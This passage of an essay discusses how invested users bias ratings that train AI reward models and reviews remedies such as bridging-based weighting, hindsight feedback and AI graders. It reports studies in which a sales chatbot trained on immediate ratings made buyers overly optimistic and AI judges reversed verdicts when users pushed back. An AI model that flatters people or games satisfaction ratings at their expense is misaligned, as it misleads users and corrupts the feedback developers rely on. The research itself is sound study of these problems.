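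A model fitted only to the ratings cannot be used to separate bias from taste. If invested users give unusually high ratings to short answers without caveats, they may enjoy brevity, or they may be overlooking errors that the caveats would have covered. Both explanations produce the same offsets and slopes. If the developer knows which answers contain failures, they can check whether invested users also give unusually high ratings to short answers that are correct. If so, taste is the likelier explanation, and the developer has no reason to remove its effect from the ratings.

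*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, similarly argues that making any annotator model more detailed isn't enough, because statisticians must first decide what they want to measure. A company could want to know what its current users like, what they would like if they noticed every error, or what serves them best over a year, and these targets call for different corrections.

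### Separating the user from the question

A reward model can also go wrong because invested users ask different questions from other users. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a problem of cause and effect, in which a prompt and its two candidate responses are the treatment and the user's choice between them is the outcome. To learn how a kind of response affects people's choices, the developer needs different kinds of people to see it. But users write their own prompts. If medical experts ask about obscure conditions and prefer technical language, the reward model may attribute that preference to the topic.

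Nie and colleagues found at Meta that the ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict ratings from the type of use rather than the quality of the response.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested possible remedies on Anthropic's public comparisons, with some labels added artificially. Half the simulated raters favored helpfulness and half favored harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, every reward model correctly predicted fewer than 55% of a group's choices on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts between groups, and improved further when they trained the model to ignore clues about which group a prompt came from.

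Correlated qualities in the responses cause a similar problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained reward models on responses where truthfulness and following instructions had a correlation of 0.6. Accuracy was 67.8% on responses like those in training but 59.7% on responses where the two qualities conflicted. A reward model trained mostly on answers that were both warm and correct could likewise fail on one that is warm but wrong.

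The most reliable remedy is to break these links when collecting the data. A developer could show a small random share of prompts and responses to people who didn't write the prompts, including newcomers and long-term subscribers. Many conversations are too private for that, so the developer would have to use prompts that people had agreed to share, which may be unusually impersonal. The experiments also assumed that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. Even with perfect data, the method would show only what invested users prefer for each kind of question, not whether they had missed an error.

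### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, reduces the power of any one faction by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. Goyal and colleagues give the formula, which in words is:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's slant)

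The last term accounts for support that comes from one side. The quality estimate is what remains, so a note scores well only if people at different positions find it helpful. The system infers those positions from the ratings, so it needs no separate data on anyone's politics.

If the main divide among an assistant's users were between its fans and everyone else, the same idea could be applied to its answers. In this simplified and invented example, fans provide 90% of the ratings:

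| | Fans | Other users | Average of all ratings | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain answer | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 4.1 |
| Wrong, warm answer | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.18 | 3.3 |

Averaging all ratings ranks the wrong answer first, but weighting the groups equally puts the correct answer well ahead, even though fans still gave most of the ratings.

Goyal and colleagues add another number for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the quality estimates after accounting for generosity and position. Raters with a higher number get more influence. On 45 million real ratings, this version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard system's accuracy on popular notes. Accuracy here means agreement with the estimates that emerge from many more ratings, because there is no agreed truth about which notes are good.

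The approach would be harder to use with a chatbot. Many people rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a given answer, so the developer would need to show answers to several people or group similar answers together. The largest divide among users might also be between those who like long answers and those who like short ones, and then the formula would not correct for loyalty. And if both sides miss the same error, they will agree on the wrong answer.

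*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI models on this kind of feedback so that they write notes a diverse community finds helpful. People would still decide which notes to show. This feedback suits public notes because they are meant for everyone. But a private answer about someone's novel only needs to suit one person, and requiring strangers to agree on it could make the assistant bland.

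### Rating after the outcome

Users don't penalize some errors because they rate answers too early. Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, in which people rate an answer after seeing what came of it. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so they simulated outcomes during training. An AI model played a shopper who talked to a sales chatbot, decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the shopper's requirements, and only then judged the conversation.

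The timing of a rating matters because a chatbot can earn a good immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it can't influence an outcome simulated separately from the conversation in this way. When Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings improved both.

They then tried the chatbots on the 200 people described earlier. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the buyer's requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement, with the top score for the lowest available price. Not buying scored 0. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, and 64% regretted their purchase. Those who used the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback averaged 0.43, and 23% regretted theirs. These outcomes were unusually easy to simulate, because a television either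 has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the effects of something like career advice would be much harder to simulate.

A company could run the programmer's reminder code with the clock set to the day after the change, then show her the late reminder before asking for a rating. She would see the failure, but she might still forgive it or blame her own instructions. Hindsight therefore reduces ignorance more reliably than it reduces commitment, and this study could not test its effect on commitment because the participants had none.

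### AI graders as second raters

A company could use an AI model as a second rater, with no subscription or months of setup to bias its ratings. This would be less useful if AI models had learned escalation of commitment from human writing. Two studies have tested this, and both suggest that models do not automatically show the bias.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model, 2,000 times. On average, it gave the previously funded division these amounts, in millions of dollars out of 20:

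| | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Model had chosen the division | 14.41 | 4.65 |
| Model had inherited the choice | 14.19 | 5.18 |

The model sharply cut funding for a failing division, and cut it slightly more when it had chosen the division itself. In the recent replication with people, participants who had chosen a failing division still gave it 8.41.

The result changed with the setting. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy advised the other. These figures may be unreliable because the average allocation reported for all the pairs doesn't match the averages for the two groups. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, owned stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and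 college fees. It gave that division 69% of the budget on average. Someone with those stock options would have a selfish reason to fund the division, so the model may have been playing the part sensibly.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, for the sunk-cost effect. The model decided whether to continue failing projects, with or without a sentence about money already spent. That sentence raises people's willingness to continue by roughly 35 percentage points. For the model, the difference was zero in nine of twelve conditions and under two points in the rest. Neither naming the sunk-cost effect in the prompt nor using a textbook example made a difference. However, the scenarios stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the right choice fairly plain.

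The same model could give in to other pressures. When Bose told it that it was in a famous conformity experiment, it sided with a unanimous wrong majority 83% of the time, but it never did so when the experiment wasn't named. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, and neither asked a model to grade answers. They support some simple precautions: a company should have its graders work separately and shouldn't ask them to play a loyal customer.

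Sycophancy remains a weakness, since most of the AI judges that Wu tested changed their verdicts when a user urged them to reconsider. A company can hide users' opinions from its graders, but this also hides users' reports of faults that the graders miss.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that these blind spots overlap with the ones that produce bad answers. They asked a model to choose between a revision that fixed a planted error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could also fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only after a user's complaint. An AI grader with no investment in the assistant may therefore still share its blind spots. If both have the same wrong information about a scheduling library, the grader will approve the wrong answer. A grader that can run the code or look up the documentation would be a better check than one that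 relies on what it learned in training.

### Objections to discounting loyal users

Loyal users often know a product best. The programmer has seen her assistant fail in ways a newcomer hasn't yet discovered, and a company that ignores her may lose its most useful critic. Newcomers also have biases. In the month-long experiment with friendly chatbots, participants were more drawn to the warm versions at first than after weeks of use. These are good reasons not to assume that invested users are poor judges, but their accuracy is still worth measuring. A rater model can show that they are more accurate about obscure bugs and less accurate about debatable advice, and weight their ratings accordingly.

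Discounting invested users' ratings can also hide real needs. People who rely on an assistant because they are disabled or isolated may look highly invested on any measure, and they may need things that casual users never think about. If a company halves the weight of their ratings, it also halves the weight of those needs. It can reduce this risk by reporting each group's ratings separately before combining them, and by discounting only the kinds of judgement in which known failures have revealed a bias. Neither step helps if a group is too small to appear in the test.

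Weighting some ratings more heavily also invites manipulation, because people who know about the weights have a reason to qualify for the higher ones. Community Notes treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes, and support from neutral raters counts heavily. A fan club with a supply of new accounts could exploit the same rule. Simulated coordinated attacks moved the quality estimates much less in Goyal and colleagues' version than in the standard system. Their theoretical argument covers naive attackers, though. A patient group could rate honestly for months to earn influence and then use it in one campaign. Keeping the weights secret would make this harder, but users would have no way to tell whether the company was treating them fairly.

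The company can also manipulate the weights. If it has enough freedom to decide who counts as invested, it could make an unpopular new model look successful by discounting the ratings of everyone who preferred the old one. It should set the weights before it sees the results and ask outsiders to check them against known failures.

### Discounting people or narrowing the question

Reweighting is also imprecise. If the company in the 70/30 example has already corrected for participation, halving the weight of invested users raises the correct answer's share from 68% to only 73%. To reach 80%, the company would have to ignore invested users completely and would lose their views on tone, length and everything else.

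The alternative is to use ratings only for what users can judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) helps explain why this is fairer by distinguishing between treating annotators' judgements as an extension of the developer's own, as evidence about some matter, and as having authority in themselves. The programmer's rating is evidence about factual matters, such as whether a library adjusts for daylight-saving time, but a test of the library is better evidence. She does have authority over whether she likes a brisk tone, and her investment gives the company no reason to count her answer less.

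Meta already does part of this. Han and colleagues used hearts to measure what users liked, but trained the helpfulness score on comparisons by expert annotators. The split works only if the heart score has a modest weight, since giving it a lot of weight made their chatbot less helpful.

A stricter design would check answers for errors before asking for preferences. In the original comparison, users had to choose between a correct plain answer and a wrong warm one, so anyone who valued warmth had to vote for the error. If the company instead offers two correct answers, one plain and one warm, it can count every vote in full, and invested users can get the warmth they like without teaching the model to make mistakes.

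This works only where someone can check the answer. For advice about a career or a marriage, a company may have to combine ratings given months later with the views of people who have no stake in the assistant, and accept that some of the bias will remain. Checking also costs far more than collecting a thumbs-up, so the company could reserve it for answers where a mistake would do real harm and those where invested and uninvested users disagree most.
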